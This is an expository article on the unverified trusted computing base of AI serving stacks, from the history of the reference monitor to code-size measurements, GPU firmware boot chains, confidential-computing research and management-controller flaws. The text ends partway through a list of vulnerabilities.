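# The unverified trusted computing base of modern AI software stacks

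## What a trusted computing base is and what an AI system's contains

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components whose failure alone could break a stated property of a computer system. These components may be chips, firmware (software that runs on a device's own processors, below the operating system) or ordinary programs. A component is trusted if people rely on it, whether or not anyone has shown it to be trustworthy. A large TCB is therefore a liability, because the failure of any one of its components could break the property.

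The trusted computing base of an AI system such as a chat assistant has many layers. The operator promises customers that strangers will not read their conversations, and tries to keep the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from leaking. Both depend on the program that answers requests, Python packages by many authors, the libraries and driver for the graphics processing unit (GPU) that does most of the arithmetic, the operating system, and the firmware and silicon underneath. Engineers have tested nearly all of this but formally verified very little of it. Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a mathematical model of a program meets a written specification in every case the model covers.

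### Where the term comes from

The idea of a trusted computing base is older than the term. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to do so safely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the panel's view that the unsolved threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. Commercial systems of the day had controls, but their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls protected only against accidents. Anderson also thought there was little chance of adding security later, because the controls have to govern many actions that the operating system takes on a user's behalf.

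The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by a subject (a user or a running program) to an object (a file, a region of memory, a device) against a list of permitted accesses. A sound reference monitor must be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and small enough that someone can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete. The first two requirements must hold in every possible case, and the third, which later systems gave up, makes it possible to verify that they do.

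Nibaldi (1979), in the MITRE report *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined the base as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms and treated it as an implementation of the reference monitor. Hardware can do much of the checking. On the machines Nibaldi describes, each memory reference goes through a descriptor, which records where a segment of memory starts, how long it is and which kinds of access are legal. The software only has to fill in the descriptors correctly, and changing them requires the processor's privileged mode. Nibaldi warned that if untrusted software also runs in that mode, it can subvert the controls and make the whole arrangement useless. Most device drivers on present-day servers run in privileged mode.

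Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, describes the trusted computing base as the security kernel plus a second group of components, called "trusted processes". The security kernel is the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor. Designers had put the security rules into the kernel, but found that some useful services broke them. For example, a print spooler has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest. One rule forbids a program to write to anything classified lower than itself, so the spooler may not delete a lower-classified file after printing it. The designers exempted the spooler from this rule, and any program with such an exemption is a trusted process. Rushby complained that nobody at the time could state what a proof about the kernel and trusted processes together would have to establish. In *A Trusted Computing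 Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) also complained that security kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured.

The definition of a trusted computing base still in use comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which applied the term to all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the government moved in this period from funding research and purpose-built systems to evaluating commercial products. Few commercial products had a small monitor at their centre, so the standard accepted a base of any size, up to the entire system, and graded the result. Assurance came mostly from testing in the lower classes, and from the structure of the design and increasingly rigorous analysis in the higher ones.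 Near the top of the scale, most components of a system could be completely untrusted. An AI server resembles the systems in the lowest classes. Nobody designed its trusted computing base, so the only way to identify it is to ask which components could break the security policy if they failed.

### The base depends on the property

The answer to that question depends on what counts as failure. Nibaldi gave four example policies for designing a base. Two govern reading information and two govern modifying it, and in each pair, one has rules fixed from outside and the other leaves them to the information's owner. Nibaldi noted that none of the four directly addressed denial of service.

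One of Rushby's examples shows how the contents of the trusted computing base depend on the property required. A device sits between a computer and a network and encrypts what passes. Data enter through a "red" component, go through an encryption unit and leave through a "black" component. Packet headers have to travel unencrypted, so a second channel carries them from red to black around the encryption unit. A simple program on this bypass, called a censor, checks that the traffic looks like headers. The required property is that users' data never reach the network unencrypted. If each component has its own box and the boxes are wired together only as described, the censor is the only software whose failure could break the property. The red component is outside the base, even though it handles every secret unencrypted and its software is too large and complex to verify. If the required property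 were instead that messages arrive unaltered, the red and black components would both be inside the base, since either could corrupt a message.

For an AI system three properties cover most of what people expect from the machinery under the model:

1. Confidentiality: the weights and the users' data reach only those whom the operator has authorised.
2. Isolation: a workload (a program and its data, run for one customer or one purpose) can neither observe nor affect the host machine or other workloads, except through channels that the operator has opened.
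3. Correct computation: the machine performs the computation that the program defines, with the weights it names, and no other.

One could add availability, whether the service answers at all. A plain crash breaks none of the three.

### One request through the layers

When a customer types a question to a chat assistant, it travels over an encrypted connection to a data centre, where the serving software checks who is asking, converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and groups the request with other customers' requests so that the GPU can work on many at once. The serving software also keeps intermediate results for each conversation in GPU memory, and a mistake in its bookkeeping can put one customer's text into another's answer.

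Programmers write much of this software in Python. The interpreter executes the program, and packages from outside authors provide most of the functions the program does not implement itself. All the packages in a process share its memory, so even a package that only formats log messages could read the weights.

The next component is the machine-learning framework, and the best known is PyTorch. It expresses the neural network as a sequence of operations on large arrays of numbers, such as matrix multiplication, and selects a GPU kernel for each operation. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on the GPU.

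The GPU runtime, such as Nvidia's CUDA, allocates memory on the GPU and launches GPU kernels. Numerical libraries supply many of these kernels ready-made, and compilers generate others.

The driver sits below the runtime and is the code through which the operating system and programs control the GPU. Part of it runs inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, which divides memory, processor time and files among programs. This part of the driver sets up the tables that determine which memory the GPU can reach.

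Firmware on small processors inside the GPU starts the GPU, manages its power and helps schedule its work. The GPU then reads the weights from memory, multiplies, adds and writes the results back.

The chip returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The serving software picks one token, turns it into text and sends it to the customer, and the process repeats for the next token. In its simplest form, this procedure takes about 500 passes through the layers to produce a 500-token answer.

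Before the question arrives, orchestration software such as Kubernetes has decided which machine runs the program and which files, passwords and network connections the program gets. It normally starts the program in a container, a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system but shares the host's operating-system kernel. A cloud provider may also use a hypervisor underneath, which runs several virtual machines on one computer and isolates them from each other. The server's circuit board also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and update the machine remotely.

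Which of these layers are in the trusted computing base depends on the property:

| Layer | Confidentiality | Isolation | Correct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software, Python packages, framework | inside | outside | inside |
| GPU runtime, numerical libraries, compilers | inside | mostly outside | inside |
| Operating-system kernel, with its part of the driver | inside | inside | inside |
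| Hypervisor, where there is one | inside | inside | inside |
| Firmware and chips | inside | inside | inside |
| Orchestration | inside | inside | inside, for anyone who relies on a named program |

The upper layers are outside the trusted computing base for isolation because isolation has to hold even when the workload is hostile. The GPU runtime is also outside because it runs in the workload's own process, but the helper programs that use the host's privileges to give a container access to the GPU are inside. Orchestration cannot change what a program computes, but it can start a different program.

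Under the Orange Book's definition, correct enforcement of a security policy depends on both the trusted computing base's mechanisms and the parameters that administrators enter. In a data centre, those parameters are the access rules of the orchestration software, and one wrong rule can expose the model weights even if the software has no flaws.

### What a proof consists of

A formal proof about a component involves a specification, a model of the code, a set of assumptions and a checker. One example of such a component is the separation kernel, which Rushby proposed as a remedy for oversized security kernels. It lets several components share one processor as if each had its own machine, and leaves it to them to decide who may read what. Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had built one that ran on a minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory.

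The specification is the precise statement of what the component must do. Take two components, red and black, on one shared machine. Let REDABS be the function that maps each state of the shared machine to the state of the private machine that red appears to have, and let BLACKABS do the same for black. Suppose the shared machine executes an operation on red's behalf and so passes from state X to state Y. Rushby requires that

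REDABS(Y) = REDOP(REDABS(X)) and BLACKABS(Y) = BLACKABS(X),

where REDOP is some operation of red's private machine. By the first equation, red finds exactly what it would have found if it had been alone. By the second, nothing changes for black. Four more conditions extend the demand to input and output devices and to the choice of the next operation. Real components do need to communicate, of course, and Rushby's way round this is to cut the permitted channels before the proof starts: wherever red and black share an object, each gets its own copy. If the two are then completely isolated, the channels that he cut were the only ones.

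The proof concerns a model of the code, a mathematical description of its possible states and operations, and covers only what the model includes. If the model leaves out time, for example, the proof cannot rule out a leak through how long an operation takes. Nibaldi set out a chain of three links, from policy to formal specification, from specification to program, and from program to machine code. A system called "verified" may have proofs for only some of these links. The builders of KSOS, a secure operating system of the 1970s, analysed its high-level specification but, according to Rushby, provided only "illustrative" proofs about the implementation.

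Assumptions are what a proof takes for granted, and most of them are usually about the hardware. Direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor, was a problem for separation kernels because on most machines of the time it also bypassed the hardware that protects memory. The British designers banned it. An AI server can't do without it, because its GPUs and network cards constantly move data this way, so the hardware that limits which memory they can reach has to be part of the trusted computing base.

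The checker is a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, that examines each step of the proof. If the checker is sound, it does not matter who or what found the proof. Researchers have completed such proofs for a few substantial programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

Unverified code may have no faults, but nobody has shown that it is correct in every case. Anderson discussed tiger teams, which test a system by trying to break into it, and wrote that if a team fails, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown. (In 1972 this was hypothetical, because no team known to the panel had failed.) Testing gives better evidence about ordinary use. The requests a service handles today are a fair sample of the ordinary requests it will get tomorrow, and years of heavy use and comparison against reference results are real evidence that a matrix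 multiplication library works. But an attacker looks for the case that nobody tried, so testing is better evidence for correct computation under ordinary load than for confidentiality or isolation under attack. The lack of proofs matters most for those two properties.

Even a stack proved correct from the chip to the last Python package would faithfully run a model that gives false or dangerous answers. Every layer treats the weights as data, and correctness means only that the machine computes with them as the program directs. A correct stack does limit how far the damage can spread. If the system executes commands from the model's output, isolation confines the effects of any command to the workload. It does not prevent harm through a channel that the operator opened on purpose, such as an email account or a payment service.

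## How large each layer is and how much depends on it

A component's size gives a rough idea of how much work it would take to verify and how many flaws it has while unverified. How much harm a flaw could do depends instead on the component's privileges, who can send it input, and how many systems use it.

### Ways of measuring size

Software size is usually measured in source lines, which exclude blank lines and comments. For Linux, the operating-system kernel on most AI servers, the count depends on the tool. In June 2026 the blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four counting tools on the same copy of version 7.2-rc1. The three that can separate code from comments counted 30.5, 32.4 and 32.5 million source lines. The lowest count is from cloc, which by default skips the files that describe circuit boards. The 43 million in the title includes every line of every file,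 even documentation. Press reports also use different counting methods. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) gives 40.1 million lines for version 6.14-rc1, while Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* gives 39.2 million for 7.0-rc1, a later and larger version.

A count of source lines includes data files, test scripts and other text that never runs on a server. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, daroc (2026) counted 19.2 million lines in only the C files of Linux 6.19. That figure excludes header files, which hold definitions that many C files share and make up 8.4 million lines of version 7.2-rc1.

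For closed software, outsiders can measure only binary size, the size of the compiled files, and this can mislead too. The blog threedots.ovh lists the main file of Nvidia's GPU driver at 44 MB in the proprietary version and 6.3 MB in the version with published source, although Nvidia builds both from the same code. The proprietary file includes some firmware. The open version also relies on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver. The GSP's firmware is closed, and Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* puts the files for one driver series at 62 MB. Moving work to this firmware makes the privileged driver smaller but keeps that work inside the trusted computing base.

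Linux keeps much of its code in modules that it loads only for matching hardware, so neither measure shows how much code a given machine loads into memory. The largest Linux driver, for AMD graphics, has about 6.35 million lines, and a server with only Nvidia GPUs needs none of them.

Even less code is reachable, meaning that some input could cause it to run. *MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) cites a survey of Ubuntu desktop programs in which the average program used about 5% of the GNU C library, the standard library most Linux programs rely on, and no program used more than 18%.

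Another measure counts only the code that runs with privilege. *Glider* (2014), a redesign of GPU drivers for AMD and Intel chips, leaves a small part of the driver in privileged mode and measures that part's size and attack surface, meaning the calls through which other programs can reach it. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first removed code for other GPUs and features that Glider lacked from the conventional drivers. Glider's attack surface was still 84% smaller on the AMD chip and 90% smaller on the Intel one.

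### The figures

Most of the numbers for the upper layers come from two studies at Chalmers University of Technology. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined 15 container images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) measured shared libraries, files of compiled code that several programs can use.

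| Component | Size | Version or date | Source of the figure | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 30.5 to 32.5 million source lines | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | sk | open |
| AMD GPU driver in Linux | about 6.35 million lines, apparently with comments and blanks | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | sk | open |
| Nvidia driver, main privileged file | 6.3 MB (open version), 44 MB (proprietary) | undated | threedots.ovh | published for the open version |
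| Nvidia GSP firmware | 62 MB | driver series R535 | Phoronix | closed, source size unknown |
| cuDNN, Nvidia's neural-network library | about 1.55 GB | images from 2020–2022 | Zhang and colleagues | closed, source size unknown |
| PyTorch's main GPU library | 841 MB, of which 729 MB is GPU code | PyTorch 2.3.1 | Zhang and Ali-Eldin | open |
| All shared libraries of a vLLM server | 3.9 GB in 170 files | vLLM 0.6.3 | Zhang and Ali-Eldin | open, with closed Nvidia libraries |
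| Machine-learning container image | 4.5 to 15.1 GB | images from 2020–2022 | Zhang and colleagues | mixed |

vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models. The rows overlap, since a vLLM server loads PyTorch's libraries and Nvidia's, so they do not add up to a total. The container images also contained a great many packages. Across the 15 images, Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,051 packages from the Linux distribution's package manager, 538 from Python's and 203 from Conda, another package manager popular with data scientists.

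Some of the most heavily used components are closed. Nvidia published the source code of its privileged driver modules, but not of the components that run in ordinary programs, such as CUDA. Outsiders can test these libraries or disassemble the binaries, but they can't prove anything about the source code without having it.

All the open projects are growing fast. Zhang and colleagues found that PyTorch gained about 0.4 million lines a year on average and TensorFlow, the other leading framework, about 0.5 million. Linux added some 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and 7.2-rc1, even while its developers were removing old drivers. Anyone who proved such a program correct would have to keep repairing the proof as the code changed.

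### How much of the code a workload uses

Most of the library code on an inference server never runs. Zhang and Ali-Eldin built a tool, Negativa-ML, that runs a workload, records which code it uses and erases the rest from the libraries. Earlier tools could do this for CPU code, but GPU code was harder because Nvidia does not document how it is laid out in the library files.

Negativa-ML gets around this by recording calls to a driver function that looks up GPU kernels by name. A program calls this function once for each GPU kernel it launches, however often that GPU kernel runs, so recording the calls slows the program less than ordinary profiling does. In one test, it lengthened the run by 41%, compared with 126% for Nvidia's profiler. Some GPU kernels start others without going through the lookup function, but the compiler puts these in the same block of binary code as the GPU kernel that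 starts them, so the tool keeps or erases whole blocks. It keeps a block if it is compatible with the machine's GPU and contains at least one recorded GPU kernel.

In tests of ten workloads on four frameworks, the tool removed 46% to 72% of the CPU code and 66% to 75% of the GPU code, measured by size. The reduced libraries gave essentially the same outputs. For vLLM running Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the tool removed 93% of 873,000 CPU functions and 97% of 7,690 blocks of GPU code.

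At least 80% of the erased GPU blocks were for other generations of GPU, and a single PyTorch library contained code for six generations. An operator who builds the libraries for one kind of GPU can leave out the code for the others, which no request will ever use, without tracing anything.

Which of the remaining code goes unused depends on the workload. Zhang and Ali-Eldin measured how much different workloads overlap in what they use from PyTorch's main GPU library. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The similarity between workloads was 0.73 to 0.96 for CPU functions, and each workload used less than a tenth of the functions in the library. For GPU kernels it was only 0.06 to 0.42. Many models therefore rely on the same small core of CPU functions, which would be a sensible target for verification.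 GPU kernels have no such common core, so anyone who verified the kernels used by one model would have to repeat much of the work for the next.

These results show what a workload used in a trial, which may be less than it needs. The vLLM trial used a manual prompt and handled one request at a time. An unusual request, or an error that never occurred during the trial, might call a function that the tool has erased, and the program would then probably crash. *MergeShuffle*, a later paper by Zhang and Ali-Eldin, describes a tool that overwrites unused CPU code with an instruction that interrupts the program. The paper also cites a broad comparison of such tools, which found that some produce libraries that don't work correctly.

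Erasing unused code does make the trusted computing base smaller, because that code is harmless only as long as nobody can make it run. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was in an optional feature that most users didn't need but every build included. The base that remains after erasure is still large, and the vLLM server still has about 2 GB of libraries and some 61,000 CPU functions.

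Zhang and colleagues also measured how removing unused files affects known vulnerabilities. They logged which files each workload opened and deleted the rest, which reduced the size of each image by between 36% and 80%. The number of known vulnerabilities that a scanner reported fell by 66% to 99%. For one of the two images with a 99% reduction, that figure overstates the improvement, because 462 of the 887 reported vulnerabilities belonged to linux-libc-dev, a package of Linux header files for compiling other programs. The flaws are in the Linux kernel, which a container shares with its host, so deleting the package removes them from the scanner's report without fixing them.

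### Criticality

How much depends on a component can be judged by four questions, with one point for each yes:

1. Privilege: does it control a whole machine, or a whole cluster of machines?
2. Exposure: does it directly handle input from people the operator has no reason to trust, either requests from the public or calls from a hostile workload?
3. Sharing: do most AI operators use the same component or one of a few, so that one flaw would affect many of them at once?
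4. Reach: could its failure break all three properties, confidentiality, isolation and correct computation?

| Layer | Privilege | Exposure | Sharing | Properties it can break | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | no | yes | no, there are several rivals | confidentiality, computation | 1 |
| Python packages | no | some of them | the popular ones | confidentiality, computation | 0 to 2 |
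| Framework | no | yes, data made from requests | yes | confidentiality, computation | 2 |
| GPU runtime and numerical libraries | no | yes, data made from requests | yes | confidentiality, computation | 2 |
| Compilers for GPU kernels | no | rarely | yes | confidentiality, computation | 1 |
| Container runtime and GPU helper programs | yes | yes, container images and settings | yes | all three | 4 |
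| Orchestration | yes, over the cluster | only as far as access rules allow | yes | all three | 3 |
| Operating-system kernel | yes | yes, calls from workloads | yes | all three | 4 |
| Privileged part of the GPU driver | yes | yes, calls from workloads | yes | all three | 4 |
| Hypervisor, where there is one | yes | yes, from virtual machines | yes | all three | 4 |
| GPU firmware | yes | mostly through the driver | yes | all three | 3 |
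| Processor and GPU chips | yes | yes, they run the workload's instructions | yes | all three | 4 |
| Management controller | yes | only from the management network | yes, there are few suppliers | all three | 3 |

The container runtime starts containers on a machine. It and the GPU helper programs score as high as Linux because they run with the host's full privileges while processing settings that a customer may have written.

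The evidence is patchy, but it suggests that AI software stacks often share components. Zhang and colleagues found cuDNN in 12 of their 15 images. Three of the four frameworks in Zhang and Ali-Eldin's study load the same main GPU library from PyTorch, so a flaw in that library would affect all three.

The contents of a request reach the GPU kernels as well as the serving software, so both are exposed to attack. *CuFuzz* (2026), a tool that tests CUDA programs on large numbers of altered inputs, assumes that an attacker can craft a request to trigger a memory error in a GPU kernel and so leak data or take control of the program. It also assumes that the host's operating system, the CUDA runtime, the driver and the hardware are trusted. That is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a testing tool, but it means trusting several of the layers with four points.

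Equal weights are only a convention, and the right answers vary with the operator. A company that runs only its own programs on its own machines has no hostile customers whose workloads call Linux. It still isn't safe to give Linux a zero for exposure, because an attacker who takes over the serving software through a crafted request can make any call that software could make.

A layer's size does not predict how critical it is. The framework and Nvidia's libraries account for most of the gigabytes but score only 2 for criticality, because they have no privilege over the machine.

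### An example: containers and virtual machines

Suppose two customers run workloads on one server with AMD GPUs and must be isolated from each other. The operator can put each customer in a container or give each a virtual machine with its own GPU. Assume the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of Linux. The line counts below include comments and blank lines because the AMD driver's count apparently does.

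| Component | Two containers | Two virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Linux on the host, without the GPU driver | 36.2 million lines | 36.2 million lines |
| GPU driver | 6.4 million lines | outside the base |
| Container runtime and GPU helper programs | inside | outside the base |
| Program that imitates disks and network cards | not needed | inside |
| GPU firmware, chips, management controller, orchestration | inside | inside |
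| Total for Linux and the driver | 42.6 million lines | 36.2 million lines |

With virtual machines, each customer runs a separate copy of Linux and the GPU driver. A flaw in either affects only that customer, so both are outside the trusted base for isolation. Each GPU can reach only its own customer's memory, as long as the hardware that restricts direct memory access works and Linux on the host has configured it correctly. If the two customers shared one GPU, part of the driver would have to run on the host again.

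By this sum, virtual machines cut the base by only 15%, which understates the difference. Both totals are upper limits, since no server loads all of Linux. More importantly, a container can make several hundred kinds of system call to the host's Linux, and each leads into a large amount of code. Programs in a virtual machine make their system calls to the virtual machine's own Linux and reach the host only through KVM and the imitated devices. A hostile customer can therefore reach much less of the host's code, even though there is almost as much of it. To make the base itself small, the operator would need a hypervisor that doesn't depend on Linux. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 can act as one and has roughly 10,000 source lines.

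### Estimating defects from size

People often estimate the number of flaws in a program as

defects = density × lines,

where density is the average number of defects per line. Take, purely for illustration, one flaw that breaks isolation in every 100,000 source lines. Linux, with about 32.4 million, would then have 324 of them, and a program of 10,000 lines would have 0.1, or a one-in-ten chance of having any. The estimate explains why security engineers want small trusted computing bases, and it is probably right about the direction.

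The defect count is unreliable because defects are not spread evenly through the code. One of sk's tools also counts the points where a program can branch, a crude measure of how much can go wrong. In Linux 7.2-rc1 it found about 131 branch points per 1,000 lines in C files and about 8 per 1,000 in header files. Many of the headers belong to the AMD driver and consist of generated lists of hardware registers, so the formula assigns many defects to what are mostly tables of constants. Headers also made up a large part of the code in *Glider*'s much smaller base.

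Counts of reported flaws do not give the density either. In Zhang and colleagues' images, the scanner listed 218 known vulnerabilities for one version of TensorFlow and only one for a version of PyTorch. People had probably searched TensorFlow harder or reported its flaws more fully, since two frameworks that do the same job are unlikely to differ that much in quality. The study found few reported flaws in machine-learning packages generally, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of scrutiny.

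For a base with several layers, all of which must hold, the corresponding estimate is a product. If layer i has a probability pᵢ of failing within a year, and the layers fail independently, then

P(the property holds) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If ten layers each have a 5% risk of failure and fail independently, the property holds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a stack of fairly reliable layers can be quite unreliable. In practice the layers are not independent, because one compiler may build several of them and the same misunderstanding of the hardware may appear in both the driver and the firmware. When failures tend to occur together, the true probability is higher than the product, and it reaches 95% if all ten layers fail together or not at all.

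Assuming independence can instead understate the risk when an attacker has to break two barriers in turn, such as a container and the virtual machine around it. If each has a 5% risk of being broken, the combined risk comes out as 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But a single flaw in the processor could defeat both barriers, so the true risk could be as high as 5%. Operators who add a second barrier should therefore check which components the two share before multiplying their risks.

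## Chips, firmware and management controllers

An AI server has many small processors besides the CPUs that run Linux, including some in its GPUs and network cards and on its motherboard. Much of their firmware starts before the operating system and keeps running underneath it. An operator cannot uninstall this firmware and usually cannot read it.

| Processor or firmware | Who signs the code | Who can read the source | What it can reach |
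|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP), in the GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia | decides which firmware may start on the GPU |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Nvidia | Nvidia | the GPU's settings and memory, and any host memory open to the GPU |
| Secure Processor (SEC2), in the GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia | protected GPU memory, which it sets up and erases |
| Network card, such as Nvidia's ConnectX | the card's maker | mostly the maker | all traffic through the card, and any host memory open to it |
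| Management controller | the server maker or its firmware supplier | anyone, for the OpenBMC project's code; the supplier, for AMI's MegaRAC | the whole server, even when it is switched off |
| Boot firmware on the circuit board | the server maker | mostly the maker and its suppliers | the whole machine, until the operating system takes over |

Signatures link these components. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a chain of trust in which each layer checks the next before starting it, beginning with a "root" that nothing else checks. The server's boot firmware checks the operating system in this way. Many manufacturers preload the firmware with certificates from Canonical, Red Hat and Microsoft, and the machine stops if the signature on the operating system's first program matches none of them.

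### How a data-centre GPU starts

The GPU has its own chain. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it for Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, watched it on a Hopper H100 by intercepting the work of Nvidia's driver. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

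1. When the GPU gets power, the FSP starts from code that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. This code checks the rest of the FSP's firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that checks it as well.
2. The driver waits until the FSP is ready. It then loads two firmware images into ordinary system memory: a small loader called the FMC, and the GSP's main program, GSP-RM. Both images normally come with the driver.
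3. The driver sends the FSP a single message. It contains the address of the loader, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key, a signature and the start-up settings for the GSP.
4. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it.
5. The loader reserves memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it, checks that image too and starts it.
6. GSP-RM and the driver now communicate through two queues in system memory. The driver puts commands in one, and the GSP carries them out and puts results and notices in the other.

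The driver supplies the firmware, but the check works even if the driver is malicious, since any change to an image would invalidate its signature. Copying the loader before checking it prevents a hostile host from swapping the image after the check. The driver supplies the public key along with the signature, so the check is secure only if the FSP also compares that key with a value fixed in the chip. It presumably does, but the public account does not describe this step.

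On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver had to extract security code from the GPU's own boot memory and guide several processors through a sequence of stages. The newer design leaves the driver less to do and so fewer chances to go wrong. Outsiders still disagree about some details. FMC stands for "First Mutable Code" according to Gu and colleagues, and "Falcon Microcontroller" according to the Linux kernel documentation. According to the same documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can also start it on Blackwell.

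A successful start shows that the GPU is running firmware that Nvidia released. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the MLSys study, points out that this does not show the firmware is free of flaws. Because the firmware must be signed, only Nvidia can repair it, so an operator who found a flaw in GSP-RM could not fix it, even with the source code.

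### What outsiders could check in confidential mode

Since Hopper, Nvidia's GPUs have had a confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data from the owner of the server. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor and the host's operating system cannot read it. A hardware firewall protects most of the GPU's memory. Data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU through a staging buffer that the host can read, so the sender has to encrypt the data first.

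If the mode works, it removes the hypervisor, the host's Linux and the management controller from the trusted computing base for confidentiality. The processor, all of the GPU's firmware and the software inside the virtual machine stay in it.

Gu and colleagues tried to find out whether it works, though they had no specifications and most of the code was closed. They added logging to the parts of the driver that Nvidia has published. CUDA is closed, so they replaced the encryption library it calls with their own copy and recorded which keys CUDA used. By comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents, they reconstructed how the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory.

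The researchers also tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the addresses through which software reads and changes its settings. Their program read all 16 MB of register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, 1,042 (0.02%) did, and 99.78% returned zero. The slides present the 99.78% as the share of registers that the firewall hides, but this overstates its effect, because most of those addresses had returned errors even without it. The drop in non-zero values is a fairer measure. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what all of the registers that still return non-zero values do.

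The main experiments followed six paths by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What the host can see or change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | queue positions and message headers | following the GPU's activity; reordering, repeating or dropping commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | how long each transfer takes | telling large transfers from small ones |
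| Reports of memory faults | a pointer that moves with each new report | learning that a fault has occurred |
| Unified memory, which moves data between processor and GPU automatically | commands, queue entries and completion signals of SEC2's channel | pointing SEC2 at other commands, though it should reject any without a valid signature |
| Erasing GPU memory | the commands and the completion signals | watching erasures; altering the signal that one has finished |
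| CUDA programs | unknown | unknown |

On the five paths that the researchers could inspect, encryption hid transferred data and the contents of commands to the GSP. The driver signed its commands to SEC2 but did not encrypt them, so the host could read them but not alter them undetected. The other leaks were of timing and metadata, much like the packet headers that had to travel unencrypted past Rushby's encryption unit. The GSP's command queue is the most serious case because a host that can repeat or drop commands can affect what the GPU does as well as observe it. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate stealing any weights or user data this way. They recommended encrypting the metadata and making transfer times constant, and reported their findings to Nvidia.

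The unknowns in the last row matter more than the leaks, because CUDA's path carries the model weights, the customers' data and the GPU kernels. Gu and colleagues could see that CUDA fetched the right kinds of keys but not how it used them, so they could only describe what it should encrypt. For the same reason, they could not determine whether the FSP or SEC2 produces the attestation report, a signed list of up to 64 measurements that lets a customer check the GPU's firmware and settings. They also could not explain why SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, a limitation that leaves its completion signals unprotected.

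The tests covered one H100 at a time, but large models need several. When a virtual machine uses several Hopper GPUs in this mode, the links between them are left unencrypted for speed. Nvidia planned to encrypt these links with Blackwell.

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS reported on its tests of H100 machines on Google's cloud. It found that the attestation steps worked as expected but ultimately depended on firmware that outsiders could not verify and on keys that the chip makers control. A customer who uses confidential mode therefore trusts the cloud provider less but still trusts Nvidia, Intel or AMD as much as before.

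### Flaws in management controllers

Management controllers are a convenient target because they accept commands over a network. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's attack team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits.

The most serious recent case is a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, firmware used by many server makers. It let anyone who could reach the controller over the network bypass the login and become its administrator. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists its severity as 10.0, the maximum. An intruder could install malicious software beneath the operating system, replace the boot firmware, restart the server endlessly or damage the hardware by raising its voltage, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, sells protection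 against such attacks and has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the controller is designed to be able to do most of this.

AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025. Each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and each operator had to take machines out of service to install it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the affected models included the HPE Cray XD670, a server for AI training. Nobody had seen an attack at the time of that report. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue.

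Most of the later flaws require more access to begin with:

- A flaw in Supermicro's controllers let an administrator of the controller run arbitrary code on it and perhaps compromise it permanently. The attack team of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, discovered it, according to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*. The remedy is new firmware.
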